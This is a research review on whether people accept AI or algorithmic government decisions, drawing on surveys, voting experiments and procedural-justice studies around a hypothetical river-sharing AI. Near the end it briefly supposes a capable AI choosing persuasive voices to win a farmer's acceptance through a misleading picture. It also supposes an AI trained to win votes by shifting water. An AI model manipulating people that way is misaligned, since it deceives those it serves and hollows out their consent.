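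In the ninth round, the project also asked participants for their reasons. In every demographic group it measured, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because the decisions affect humans and don't affect the AI at all. Rousseau, by contrast, wanted laws to be drafted by a lawgiver whose own happiness didn't depend on ours. Courts also try to keep judges away from cases in which they have a stake. Having no stake is a good qualification for dividing something between rivals, such as four towns that all want more water, but a much worse one for choosing a community's aims, because the AI won't have to live with the result. The participants' reason is therefore a better objection to an AI that chooses values than to one that sets water shares.

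### How far the sample can be trusted

The project recruited its participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They all had reliable internet access, 67% were under 35, and they were more urban than the world's population. The project says the survey is not a nationally representative opinion poll.

A sample that doesn't match the world's population needs weights, so that each answer from an under-represented group counts for more, but weighting makes the results noisier. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield (2026), who works for the project, calculated this effect for the first seven rounds. After weighting for country, gender and age, an average round of about 1,075 people is only as precise as a random sample of about 189. If the ninth round is similar, weighting would increase the margin of error on the 36.6% figure from 3 percentage points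 to about 7, which is still far too small to explain the gap between 36.6% and 3.7%. But weights can't supply the opinions of groups missing from the sample, or show whether young city-dwellers who take online surveys think like those who don't.

### Did 58% prefer AI to their representatives?

The Collective Intelligence Project's review also reports that 58% of participants in 2025 agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. If correct, this figure would seem to contradict the evidence above.

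The figure probably belongs to a different question. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, in 2025, 58% said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% said the same of elected officials. In that round, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions than government representatives. Other accounts show a similar gap between trust in chatbots and belief that AI would make better decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three rounds and gives 50% for trust and 38% for better decisions, while Agnew, the project's research director, gives 56.6% and 37%. The review may refer to a separate question about *local* representatives, but it would be surprising if one word made a difference of 20 points.

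Even as a measure of trust, the 58% is easy to misread. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* says that 58% of people trust chatbots *more* than elected representatives. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust their representatives, at least 30% trust the chatbot and don't trust the representatives. The two figures don't show which one everyone else trusts more.

People can also trust a chatbot and still refuse to let it rule. A chatbot mostly gives advice, which people can ignore. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the sixth round, around eight in ten participants preferred AI systems that ask for permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes the systems slower.

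The belief that AI could decide better doesn't seem to be spreading quickly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that slightly more people agreed in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. But the 2026 figure, 36.6%, is no higher than the earlier ones, although AI systems had become much more capable by then. A change of a few percentage points would be hard to detect in samples like these. Still, anyone who expects people to demand AI government as soon as AI is good enough would probably have predicted a clearer rise.

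### Would people let AI replace their parliament?

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed samples that matched the adult populations of the UK and Japan in age, gender and political orientation. In November 2024 they asked people how far they would support AI helping members of parliament to make better decisions, and how far they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", over the next few years. People rated each use from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

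| | AI helps politicians decide | AI decides for politicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Japan | 2.48 | 2.21 |

In the UK, nearly four in five people gave the lowest possible score to AI taking decisions. Almost half gave the lowest score even to AI helping, so the British participants were much more hostile to AI assistance than those in the Global Dialogue. The averages cover only people who had an opinion, because Pickering and colleagues left out anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, about a quarter of the British sample.

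Respondents weren't told how well the AI would decide, and the word "robots" may have made them think of science fiction. The low scores are good evidence of how people react to AI government as they now imagine it, but weaker evidence of how they would react to a system that had outperformed their parliament for ten years.

In both Japan and the UK, younger people were more willing to let AI decide. The Global Dialogue, whose participants are mostly under 35, may therefore exaggerate support for AI government. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI decide, while in the UK trust in government made no significant difference. These results don't support the idea that AI rule appeals most to people who have given up on politicians.

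People who thought AI had many beneficial applications were more supportive of AI helping politicians and, to a lesser extent, of AI taking decisions. For the UK, the estimates imply that someone who completely agreed that AI was beneficial would score about 1.4 points higher on AI helping politicians than someone who completely disagreed. The difference would be only about half a point on AI taking decisions. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a sceptic became convinced, but they suggest that someone can be enthusiastic about AI and still want people to govern.

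Political leaning made little difference. Right-leaning people in the UK were slightly more supportive of AI decisions, while in Japan there was no significant difference between left and right. Political leaning might matter much more once people knew what the AI would decide, since participants in Liu and Moore's experiments were more willing to act on an AI's verdicts when these suited their politics.

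Earlier polls also found only minority support. In a well-known survey from IE University in Spain, 25% of respondents were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, according to the survey's report as quoted by Starke and Lünich. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. This goes further than the survey question, since someone could want an AI to make some important decisions without wanting it to replace politicians. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey from 2023 that put support for using AI in political decisions at only about 15%. The polls asked different questions, so we can't tell from them whether support has risen or fallen.

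### The same decision from a different decider

Experiments are better than polls at separating dislike of AI government from a suspicion that it would make bad decisions, because researchers can hold the decision constant and change who makes it.

In their experiment on the EU budget, Starke and Lünich showed every participant the same budget and varied only the account of who had set it. Participants rated the AI-only version lower than the politicians' version on all three kinds of legitimacy. They thought it gave citizens less influence, found the process less fair, and were less willing to accept the budget and less confident that it would achieve its goals. The differences were fairly small. When participants were told that politicians had chosen among the AI's suggestions, only their ratings of citizens' influence were lower than for politicians alone.

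Starke and Lünich had expected the AI to score better than politicians on results. But how good a decision looked to participants depended partly on who had made it, which suggests that a superior intelligence might not win people over just by governing well. The participants had little to go on except a pie chart and a short text, however, whereas people on the river can see how many fields are dry, whoever set the shares. The experiment is probably a better guide to decisions whose effects are slow or hard to trace, and a far more capable ruler might make many such decisions.

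The participants were also volunteers from a German research panel who took part in April 2019, before most people had used a capable chatbot. The experiment varied who made the decision, but it didn't test whether a long record of success would have changed participants' views.

Lünich and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with 1,205 Germans about where to build onshore wind turbines. They compared decisions made by humans alone with decisions humans made with AI support, and found much the same as in the EU experiment. Participants thought humans alone took slightly more account of citizens, but they rated the two kinds of decision about equally on process and results.

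The researchers also told some participants that the energy supply had become a security issue after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to one theory, people who see something as a threat to their security will accept extraordinary measures, which might include using AI. The security message made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the fear that people will hand power to AI in an emergency, since reading about an energy crisis is very different from living through one.

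Both experiments suggest that people mind AI much less when humans make the final choice. The province could probably have let the AI propose several sets of shares and then picked one itself without losing much perceived legitimacy. Neither experiment shows how people would react if the AI were so much better than the officials that they always picked its top recommendation.

### Better service and less control

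Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, looked at what people dislike about handing government work to AI. They analysed responses from 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three short descriptions of a government at work, one about checking tax returns, one about approving welfare claims and one about assessing risk in bail decisions. In some descriptions, officials did the work slowly and made mistakes. In others, an AI did it faster and more cheaply. The rest listed the same benefits of AI and then described one of three problems:

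- *Dependency*: the government had lost so much human expertise that it could hardly go back.
- *Contestability*: people had little chance of getting a human to review a decision.
- *Assessability*: nobody could find out how the AI reached its decisions.

After each description, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that people were losing control over its decisions. Average trust rose from 3.21 for the description of human officials to 3.71 for the one that mentioned only the AI's benefits. The feeling of lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. Participants apparently thought that the government worked better with AI and that people had less control over it. A republican such as Pettit would say that both beliefs could be true.

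When the description included one of the three problems, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose to about 5.4. For dependency, the share of people above the middle of the scale rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. The paper also gives 45.4% as the share who wanted the state to use more AI after reading about human officials, so one of these figures may be an error. The averages also show a large increase.

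These larger effects are less informative than they look, because the descriptions did more than name a problem. In the tax version of the dependency text, participants also read that the AI had made systematic errors with self-employed people's returns and that nobody had the expertise to find the cause. They may have been reacting to the errors as much as to the dependency. In the tax version of the contestability text, participants read that an "anonymous machine" made the most important decisions. One of the two questions about control then asked whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected their lives, so those who said yes may only have been repeating what they had read.

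Participants also never read about *human* officials who were impossible to replace, challenge or understand. People might object just as strongly to such officials. If so, the experiment measured what people dislike in any government, including one run by AI.

For a far more capable system, it would be most useful to compare how people respond to two AIs with the same excellent record, one that officials could replace tomorrow and one that they couldn't. If the AI that officials couldn't replace never made mistakes and people still felt the loss of control as strongly, better performance wouldn't solve the problem. The river AI is of this second kind, since it has a good record and no panel left to replace it.

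Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI's early success in government could lead to its later failure. Early gains would encourage governments to use it more widely, until people noticed how dependent they had become and lost trust. This is plausible, but the experiment compared people's reactions to different texts in a single sitting. It didn't follow people over years as AI replaced officials, so it can't show whether they would grow more worried or get used to it.

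### Choosing an algorithm to divide real money

None of the participants in these surveys and experiments faced the consequences of a decision. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) put some money at stake, but not much, since the average payment was €8.72.

The 212 participants, nearly all of them students, took part in an online experiment run through a laboratory in Hamburg. It worked as follows:

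1. Participants earned tokens in three ways: by luck in a coin toss, by effort in counting zeros on a screen, and by talent in solving a puzzle from an intelligence test.
2. The researchers put them in pairs and told them what each had earned.
3. Each participant chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, one person's choice won at random.
4. Participants later learned what the decider had done, and rated how fair it was and how happy they were with it.

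The human was a stranger who was paid the same whatever they decided. The algorithm copied the judgments of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other had earned none, about 76% of the people surveyed would have left the earnings alone, so the algorithm did so with a probability of 76%.

Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan suspected that people wanted to avoid human bias, so they gave some groups a reason to worry about it. Everyone had picked a favourite from two paintings, and in these groups the human decider could see who shared his or her taste. Earlier research had found that even trivial similarities like this can lead people to favour their own group. But letting the decider see this made no difference to participants' choice, even among those whose taste differed from the decider's.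 Participants who had earned more than their partner by effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human.

Most people chose the algorithm, but they were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by humans, whatever the decision was. This complicates using acceptance as a test of legitimacy, because people may accept a decision-maker in advance and like its decisions less afterwards. A consent theorist would give more weight to the choice, since it is closer to an agreement. A researcher who measures perceived legitimacy by asking people about decisions they have already received would find less support for the algorithm.

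Participants most disliked decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness. They were fairly tolerant of decisions based on a principle they didn't share. The algorithm made decisions with no recognisable principle more often than the humans did (13% compared with 3%), because it dealt with luck, effort and talent separately and could treat them inconsistently. The researchers accounted for this when they compared satisfaction with the algorithm and the humans.

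A far more capable intelligence might follow a principle consistently and still seem arbitrary if the principle were too complicated for people to recognise. In the river case, people might be happier with slightly worse shares that followed a rule they could state, such as "no town loses more than a tenth", than with the best shares an AI could find.

Participants in Hamburg chose the algorithm 64% of the time, while only 3.7% of people in the Global Dialogue wanted an AI to decide for their community. But the Hamburg participants couldn't settle the matter themselves. They had to choose between an algorithm that drew on the views of hundreds of people and a human who was a single stranger. The experiment shows that people don't necessarily object to an algorithm as a referee, even on a question of fairness, but not that they would want one if they could keep the decision.

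### Voting for a rule that an AI designed

Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI to divide money in an online investment game in a way that most players would vote for. Some players started with more money than others, and each decided how much to keep and how much to share for the benefit of the group. The AI's rule for paying out the shared money reduced the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little, and it won a majority against rules that humans had designed.

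The players voted on rules for dividing money in a game they were playing, so their votes are better evidence than any survey that people can prefer an arrangement designed by an AI. But the AI only proposed the rule, like Rousseau's lawgiver. The result therefore supports letting the river AI propose shares for the towns to vote on, but it is little evidence of whether the towns would accept shares the AI imposed.

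It also matters that the AI was trained to win votes. A system trained the same way to divide the river's water could win three votes to one every year by shifting water from the upstream town to the lower towns.

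## Does having a say make people accept outcomes they dislike?

Suppose the four towns vote on the AI's shares and the upstream town loses three to one. It gets the same share the AI would have imposed. Will its people accept that share more readily because they had a vote?

Research on procedural justice, the fairness of how decisions are made, suggests that having a say makes people more likely to accept outcomes they dislike. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker compared different ways of running a trial. People, including those who lost, thought a trial was fairer when each side controlled how its own case was presented. The psychologist Tom Tyler later argued that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities behave fairly. Engel summarizes this research as showing that compliance with almost any law depends most on how people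 feel officials have treated them or someone close to them.

If that is right, the province could win over the upstream town without giving it more water. It would only have to give people *voice*, a chance to put their case to whoever decides.

### Two reasons to want a say

Having a say can help people get what they want. If a farmer tells the AI that her well has run dry, it may give her more water. Thibaut and Walker explained their results in roughly this way, arguing that people who present their own evidence can expect a fairer verdict. But being given a say can also show respect. Tyler and his colleague Allan Lind thought people care whether those in power listen to them because they take it as a sign of whether they count as full members of the group.

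Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people a say too late to change anything. Lind, Kanfer and Earley did this in 1990 with students who had to work towards a goal. Some students gave their opinion of the goal before the experimenters settled it, some only after learning that it was final, and some not at all. The students who spoke early thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who said nothing did. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right.

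This is a mixed result for a very capable AI. If it could predict every objection the towns would raise, it would learn nothing by asking them, and their answers would have no more effect than if it had asked after deciding. The towns might still get the smaller benefit of having a say after a decision, but they might also conclude that the consultation was a show and resent it. People can also more easily call a procedure fair when it sets a goal for an hour's work than when it takes away a fifth of their water.

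### Fines that players chose and fines imposed on them

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites a study by Pranab Bardhan, which found that farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they have written themselves. But farmers who manage to agree on rules may be unusually cooperative to begin with, so this doesn't show that writing the rules made them more likely to follow them.

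Dal Bó and colleagues designed a laboratory experiment to get around this problem. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player met a random member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate. The players then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner, and played ten more rounds. A player's points depended on both choices:

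| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without the fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, a player always scores more by defecting. With it, she scores slightly more by cooperating if her partner cooperates, but much less if her partner defects, so a player who wants points should cooperate only if she is about 94% sure her partner will too. The fine therefore helps only if players trust each other to respond to it by cooperating.

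After each group voted, the computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it also decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The players then learned whether their votes had counted. In the next round, 72% of players cooperated in groups that had chosen the fine, compared with 50% in groups where the computer had imposed it.

Part of this gap has nothing to do with democracy. Supporters of the fine made up 76% of the players in groups that chose it, but only 52% in groups that had it imposed on them, and supporters were more cooperative once there was a fine. But everyone had voted, including the people whose votes the computer ignored. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare supporters with supporters and opponents with opponents:

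| How the player voted | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Among supporters, the same fine raised cooperation much more when their group had chosen it than when it was imposed. In a group with the same mix of supporters and opponents as the groups that voted for the fine, a chosen fine raised cooperation by an estimated 50 percentage points and an imposed one by 36, so the effect was 40% larger when the group chose.

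The effect may have arisen simply because supporters who won the vote learned that others in their group also wanted the fine. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with another 148 students and told some that at least two people in their group had voted for the fine. When the computer then imposed it, 62.5% of the supporters cooperated. The researchers estimate that knowing how others voted explains only about a fifth of the effect.

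The upstream town is in the position of the outvoted opponents, for whom the results are much less encouraging. Opponents who lost a real vote cooperated no more in the next round than opponents whose votes the computer had ignored. There were only 17 of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In rounds three to six, the outvoted opponents cooperated more, by about 30 percentage points, but the difference then faded. The opponents kept meeting supporters, who cooperated more after a real vote, and Dal Bó and colleagues attribute the increase partly to this. The vote may therefore have affected opponents mainly through its effect on supporters.

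The imposed fine also came from a computer, with no reason behind the choice. The experiment doesn't show whether people would follow a rule more willingly if an adviser with an excellent record had chosen it, or less willingly because they resented the adviser.

#### When a vote makes no difference

In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) checked the result with a method that doesn't require anyone to vote in the groups that have a rule imposed on them. They weighted the cooperation rates of supporters and opponents in groups that chose the fine by each side's share of all voters. Supporters made up about 53% of all voters, so the first-round figures give roughly 63% cooperation under a chosen fine and 50% under an imposed one.

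They then ran a new experiment in which participants added up two-digit numbers. Some groups voted on whether to receive a fixed payment or a payment for each correct answer, and the computer chose for the others. Voting for payment per correct answer didn't make people solve more sums than having it imposed on them. The researchers suggest that the earlier effect depended on players needing to know what others would do, which they didn't need to know when adding up numbers for their own pay.

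Sharing a river looks more like the first game. A farmer who leaves water for the towns downstream does so for nothing if everyone else is secretly diverting it, so a vote might help by giving each farmer more confidence in the others. But the river AI closes the sluice of any town that takes too much. The better it prevents cheating, the less the towns need to trust each other, and the less a vote is likely to add to compliance.

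### A vote on roads and wells

A larger experiment covered 49 Indonesian villages applying for money from a national development programme. Each village proposed one project chosen by the whole village and another chosen by its women. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 17 villages to choose by direct vote, while the other 32 chose at meetings, as usual.

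The meetings were open to everyone, but an average of only about 48 people came, from villages with an average population of 2,200. Most were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the villages that voted, an average of 807 people took part, or 79% of those eligible.

The vote hardly changed what kind of general project villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the general projects in villages that voted and 61% in villages that held meetings. But when Olken surveyed about five people in each village, those in the villages that voted were much happier with the projects:

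| What villagers said | Increase where the village voted |
| --- | --- |
| The project matched their wishes | 21 percentage points |
| They would benefit from it | 18 percentage points |
| They would contribute labour, money or goods | 17 percentage points |
| They were satisfied with the programme | 13 percentage points |
| They would use the project | 10 percentage points |

Most of the increase in villagers' satisfaction remained after Olken accounted for each project's type and location and how well it fitted the respondent's preferences. Location could have explained the increase because the vote moved some projects, and villagers cared where they went. Hamlets in these villages can be a kilometre or two apart, and nearly everyone Olken interviewed would rather have had a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite one somewhere else.

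Only women could vote on the women's projects, and the vote made women more satisfied on several measures. It made no significant difference to the satisfaction of men, who had to live with the same projects.

Olken's figures also allow a rough comparison between having a vote and getting a good result. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well the project matched people's wishes, a village vote added about 0.05. Getting the type of project they most wanted added about the same, and having the project in their own hamlet added about 0.10. So in these villages a vote added about half as much as having the new road or well nearby, which is a lot for something that took people a few minutes.

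These averages include both people who liked the result and people who didn't, so the gain among those who didn't may have been different. Olken also compared votes with meetings of local notables, so both groups of villages chose their own projects. A project imposed from outside might have been less popular than either. Before construction began, he measured what people said they would do. The promised contributions were mostly labour, and people in the villages that voted were, if anything, slightly less likely to promise money.

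Voting on a project didn't make villagers think any better of the village head or the president, either. Similarly, if the towns got a vote on their water, they might like the shares more without thinking any better of the province.

### Getting one's way matters more

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance for a policy by changing how they decide it. They think acceptance depends mostly on outcome favourability, or how far a decision gives people what they wanted. They still think that central parts of procedural justice theory are true.

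These claims can fit together if people judge a process partly by its result. Suppose people rate the fairness of a decision and their acceptance of it out of ten, and each extra point of perceived fairness adds half a point of acceptance. A public consultation that makes the process seem one point fairer then adds half a point of acceptance. If winning adds three points directly and also makes the process seem two points fairer, it adds four points. In this example, perceived fairness increases acceptance, but the consultation raises acceptance much less than winning does.

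Some evidence suggests that losers judge processes this way. Esaiasson also worked on a survey experiment and a case study on whether people reward politicians for responding to them. In these studies, listening to people and explaining decisions won more acceptance than following majority opinion. But this worked only if people believed that the politicians had listened to them, and people who disliked the policy found this very hard to believe.

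*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* describes two survey experiments with the general public that compared having influence over a decision with getting the preferred result. People whose side won found the decision much more acceptable than people whose side lost.

We know from this that winners are happier than losers, but in a dry year some towns have to get less water. The province needs to know whether losers who had a vote accept the result more readily than losers who didn't.

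*Do direct-democratic procedures lead to higher acceptance than political representation?* (2016) reports an online experiment in Germany in which participants read about decisions made by a direct vote, a political party or a committee of experts. On issues they considered important, participants accepted decisions more readily after a direct vote, especially if they disagreed with the result. On less important issues, the procedure made no difference.

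Of the three, the expert committee is most like the river AI, and water is one of the most important issues for a farming town. So this experiment suggests that a vote would help with the very people who are hardest to persuade. But the participants only read about a vote, and people can easily imagine accepting a loss that they might resent in practice. The outvoted players at Brown, who had points at stake, showed no such effect in the next round.

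#### Do people want a say for its own sake?

In Engel's tax experiment, people paid more for a vote on where their taxes went when the vote had more influence, which suggests that they valued voting largely for its effect on the result. Of the three voting systems used, one gave all the money to the most popular organisation, another divided it among the top three, and the third gave each organisation a share that grew with its votes.

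Each system let participants express a preference. If participants had mainly wanted to express themselves, or to feel that their opinions were respected, they should have found the systems about equally attractive.

But the alternative to voting was a random draw, which nobody could expect to choose well. A better test for a superior intelligence would replace the draw with a system that reliably chose organisations participants liked, and see whether they still paid for a vote. Those who cared only about the result would keep their money, so anyone who still paid would probably want something else from the vote, such as respect or a part in the decision.

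#### Accepting a decision and accepting who made it

Some of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring different things. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report that fair outcomes matter more than fair procedures when people say how satisfied they are with a decision's results, but that fair procedures matter more when people evaluate the institution that made the decision.

A farmer upstream could therefore be furious about her share of this year's water and still think the towns' council should keep setting shares. That may be enough to keep the arrangement going, because a council can survive many unpopular decisions if people think it is the right body to make them. The same would apply to an AI that people thought decided fairly. But a fair procedure wouldn't make the farmer content with her share, and she might still divert water at night.

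### An AI tool for people who lose

AI could also help people accept decisions that other people make. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a tool for this on 181 American crowd-workers. Participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic workers over foreign ones. The researchers told each participant that the majority had voted the other way on all three.

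The researchers varied two things. About half of the participants had already done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. About half saw an interactive map of the other people who had been interviewed, positioned by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal. Participants could click on someone on the map to read part of that person's story and hear them tell it. On average, they explored about four people's stories and listened to six minutes of audio.

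The map substantially raised participants' understanding of how the decision came about (by 0.77 standard deviations) and their trust in it (by 0.71). Its effects on their willingness to comply (0.34) and their sense that their input mattered (0.29) were smaller, and neither quite reached statistical significance. People who saw the map didn't change their minds about the policies, but they seem to have understood their opponents better.

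The interview tested voice fairly directly, and it had much less effect. It made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, which suggests that an AI's attention can give people some of what they want from a human listener. But it didn't significantly increase their trust in the decisions or their willingness to comply.

The interview also seems to have made the map less effective. The estimated 0.71 increase in trust applies to people who had not had an interview. For those who had, the increase was 0.53 smaller, or only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested in the process, so they reacted worse when the decision went against them.

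In later conversations with the researchers, one participant said that if a decision went the right way, "they must have listened", but that a loss would mean nobody had. Esaiasson found the same bias among people who disliked a policy. Another participant wasn't satisfied to hear that most people had supported a proposal, because "that's not a reason". A third would respect a decision and also protest against it, which shows that people can comply with a decision without agreeing with it.

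#### Trust in a vote that never happened

To make everyone lose, the researchers also chose the people on each participant's map so that most of them disagreed with the participant about the higher minimum wage. Participants who saw the map were therefore more inclined to trust a majority that the researchers had made up. Some people who hadn't seen it correctly suspected that the process was rigged.

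This was a reasonable way to study losers, but it also shows that perceived legitimacy can depend only weakly on real influence. Participants' votes had no effect on the outcome, yet hearing six minutes of other people's voices made the process seem considerably more trustworthy. A far more capable AI could presumably choose more persuasive voices. It could show each upstream farmer the downstream families she was most likely to pity, and leave out anyone who wasted water. She might then accept her share because of a misleading picture, so her acceptance would be poor evidence that the share was fair.

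The experiment was also small, and the decisions affected nobody's wages. The map combined voices, life stories and a display of public opinion, so we don't know which of these had the effect. The participants also believed they had lost to other people. Hearing a nurse describe a staff shortage can help people understand her vote, but it may do much less to help them accept a decision that an AI made by itself.

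### How much acceptance can a fair process buy?

Suppose 1,000 people upstream were outvoted, and 500 of them would comply willingly without any further effort by the province. If willingness to comply follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.34 standard deviations would raise that number to about 630. The range of estimates in Fulay and colleagues' study allows anything from about 520 to 740. So a tool like theirs might win over a useful minority of the losers, but several hundred would probably still be unwilling.

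A vote may most easily win over people who already like the rule. At Brown, only supporters of the fine cooperated more from the start when their group had chosen it. On the river, these supporters might be farmers who would gladly take less water if they thought everyone else would too. A vote could convince them that others will, perhaps more effectively than an order from the AI.

A town that loses every year is much harder to persuade to accept the result than one that has lost once, whose people can still believe that the others listened and might agree with them next time. After ten defeats, people have good evidence that their say doesn't affect the result, and being asked again may only annoy them. By then, having a say has failed those who wanted it mainly to influence the result, and it is less and less convincing to those who wanted it as a sign of respect.

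The province could do more for such a town by changing what the town gets, for example by paying for the lost harvests or promising that no town will lose water two years running. People can also use their say to bargain for such things. In one of Olken's villages, the head persuaded the people of one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby the district government for a road for them later. Olken found no systematic evidence that such deals explained villagers' greater satisfaction. But the upstream town will be outvoted whenever the lower towns agree, so a chance to bargain may be worth much more to it than another chance to be heard.

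## Do people come to accept what was imposed, and does that acceptance count?

Suppose the province gives the upstream town no vote or compensation, and waits. Ten years later, most people in the town say the AI's shares are fair. This could easily happen, because people often come to approve of rules they once fought. The province might then treat their approval as proof that it had the right to impose the AI.

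### Certain restrictions and uncertain ones

Psychologists have long made two contradictory predictions about how people respond to a new restriction. One is *reactance*, in which people resent losing a freedom and value it more. The other is *rationalisation*, in which they convince themselves that what they can't escape isn't so bad. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people rationalise restrictions that are certain and react against those that might still not happen.

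In their first experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some read nothing else. The rest also read that the government had decided to lower the limits. Some of them were told the change was certain, and others that it would happen only if a majority of officials voted for it, as they probably would. Compared with students who had read only about safety, those who thought the change was certain liked it more, and those who thought it was merely likely seemed to like it less. Both effects were strong among frequent drivers and absent among people who rarely drove.

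In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and most of them also read about a planned ban. Those who thought the ban was certain said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, while those who thought officials might still reject it said it mattered more, even when the chance of rejection was small. Other participants read the same information about India and showed neither effect, so people probably weren't just inferring that a law nobody opposed must be a good one.

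If this holds for the river, the province should make the AI's rule look permanent. An annual vote on whether to keep the AI would give the upstream town some hope of escape, which might keep it angry. Republicans such as Pettit want people to have this kind of exit, so the towns could most dislike the arrangement that best protects their freedom.

Two small experiments are weak evidence for that conclusion, though. The first had only about 25 people in each group, and reading a paragraph about speed limits is very different from losing a fifth of your water. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise a restriction that was very sudden or abhorrent, such as a government decision to arrange all marriages.

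In Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect were more positive about it than those surveyed just before. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes a second study, of smokers in Ontario, after a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Once the law was in force, they remembered having smoked less in those places than they had originally reported, as if to show that the law hardly affected them.

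The third study suggests that people can come to like a change more without first finding it better than they feared. Laurin surveyed Americans before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and again within three days of it, when he had hardly had time to do anything. Attitudes to his presidency improved, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the inauguration. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* adds that the improvement didn't depend on whether people had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him.

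The theory behind this research draws partly on cognitive dissonance, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, a repeat of a classic test found that students who chose to write an essay in favour of higher tuition fees were no more likely to change their attitudes than students who had to write it. This makes the explanation for Laurin's field results less certain, but doesn't undermine the results themselves.

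Much larger studies also support the basic pattern. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, used survey data on 49,674 people and ran six experiments with another 4,629. The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) explains that participants considered measures such as a speed limit or a tax on meat. Half read that the measure was about to start, and half that it had been in place for a year. Resistance was much stronger in the first group. The researchers think that people focus on their own losses before a change and on the benefits to society afterwards. If so, people in the upstream town may be slower than most to accept what was imposed, because every dry summer will remind them of what they lost.

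Laurin concludes that polls about a proposed policy overestimate how much people will oppose it once it takes effect. This probably applies to polls about AI government. About two-thirds of participants in the Global Dialogue said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under. That is good evidence that AI rule would be hard to introduce, but much weaker evidence that people would keep resisting it.

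### How Stockholm came to like its congestion charge

In 2002, Stockholm's mayor promised not to charge drivers for entering the city, and the national government then made a deal with the Green party to do it anyway. The charge began as a trial in January 2006 and ended that summer. A referendum followed in September, and the charge returned for good in 2007. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, brought together six surveys of how people would vote on it:

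| Year | Stage | Support, leaving out "don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Politicians had agreed on a trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | After the charge became permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Three years later | 67% |
| 2011 | Four years later | 68% |

The surveys covered slightly different areas, but Eliasson checked that this made little difference.

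The charge's results don't seem to fully explain why support rose. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about a fifth, and queues shrank dramatically, but people's beliefs about the charge's effects changed much less than their support did. Among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid the charge, support rose from 15% to 53%.

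The result also doesn't fit neatly with the experiments on certainty. A trial that will end in a referendum is an uncertain restriction, so it should have provoked reactance, yet support rose by 19 percentage points during the trial. Eliasson's explanation is that few people had firm views about congestion charges, so they based their opinions on their views about other issues. While politicians were fighting over a broken promise and the evils of cars, many people saw the charge as an attack on drivers. After the referendum, the parties agreed to spend the revenue on a new bypass, and the charge became a technical measure that hardly anyone wanted to fight about.

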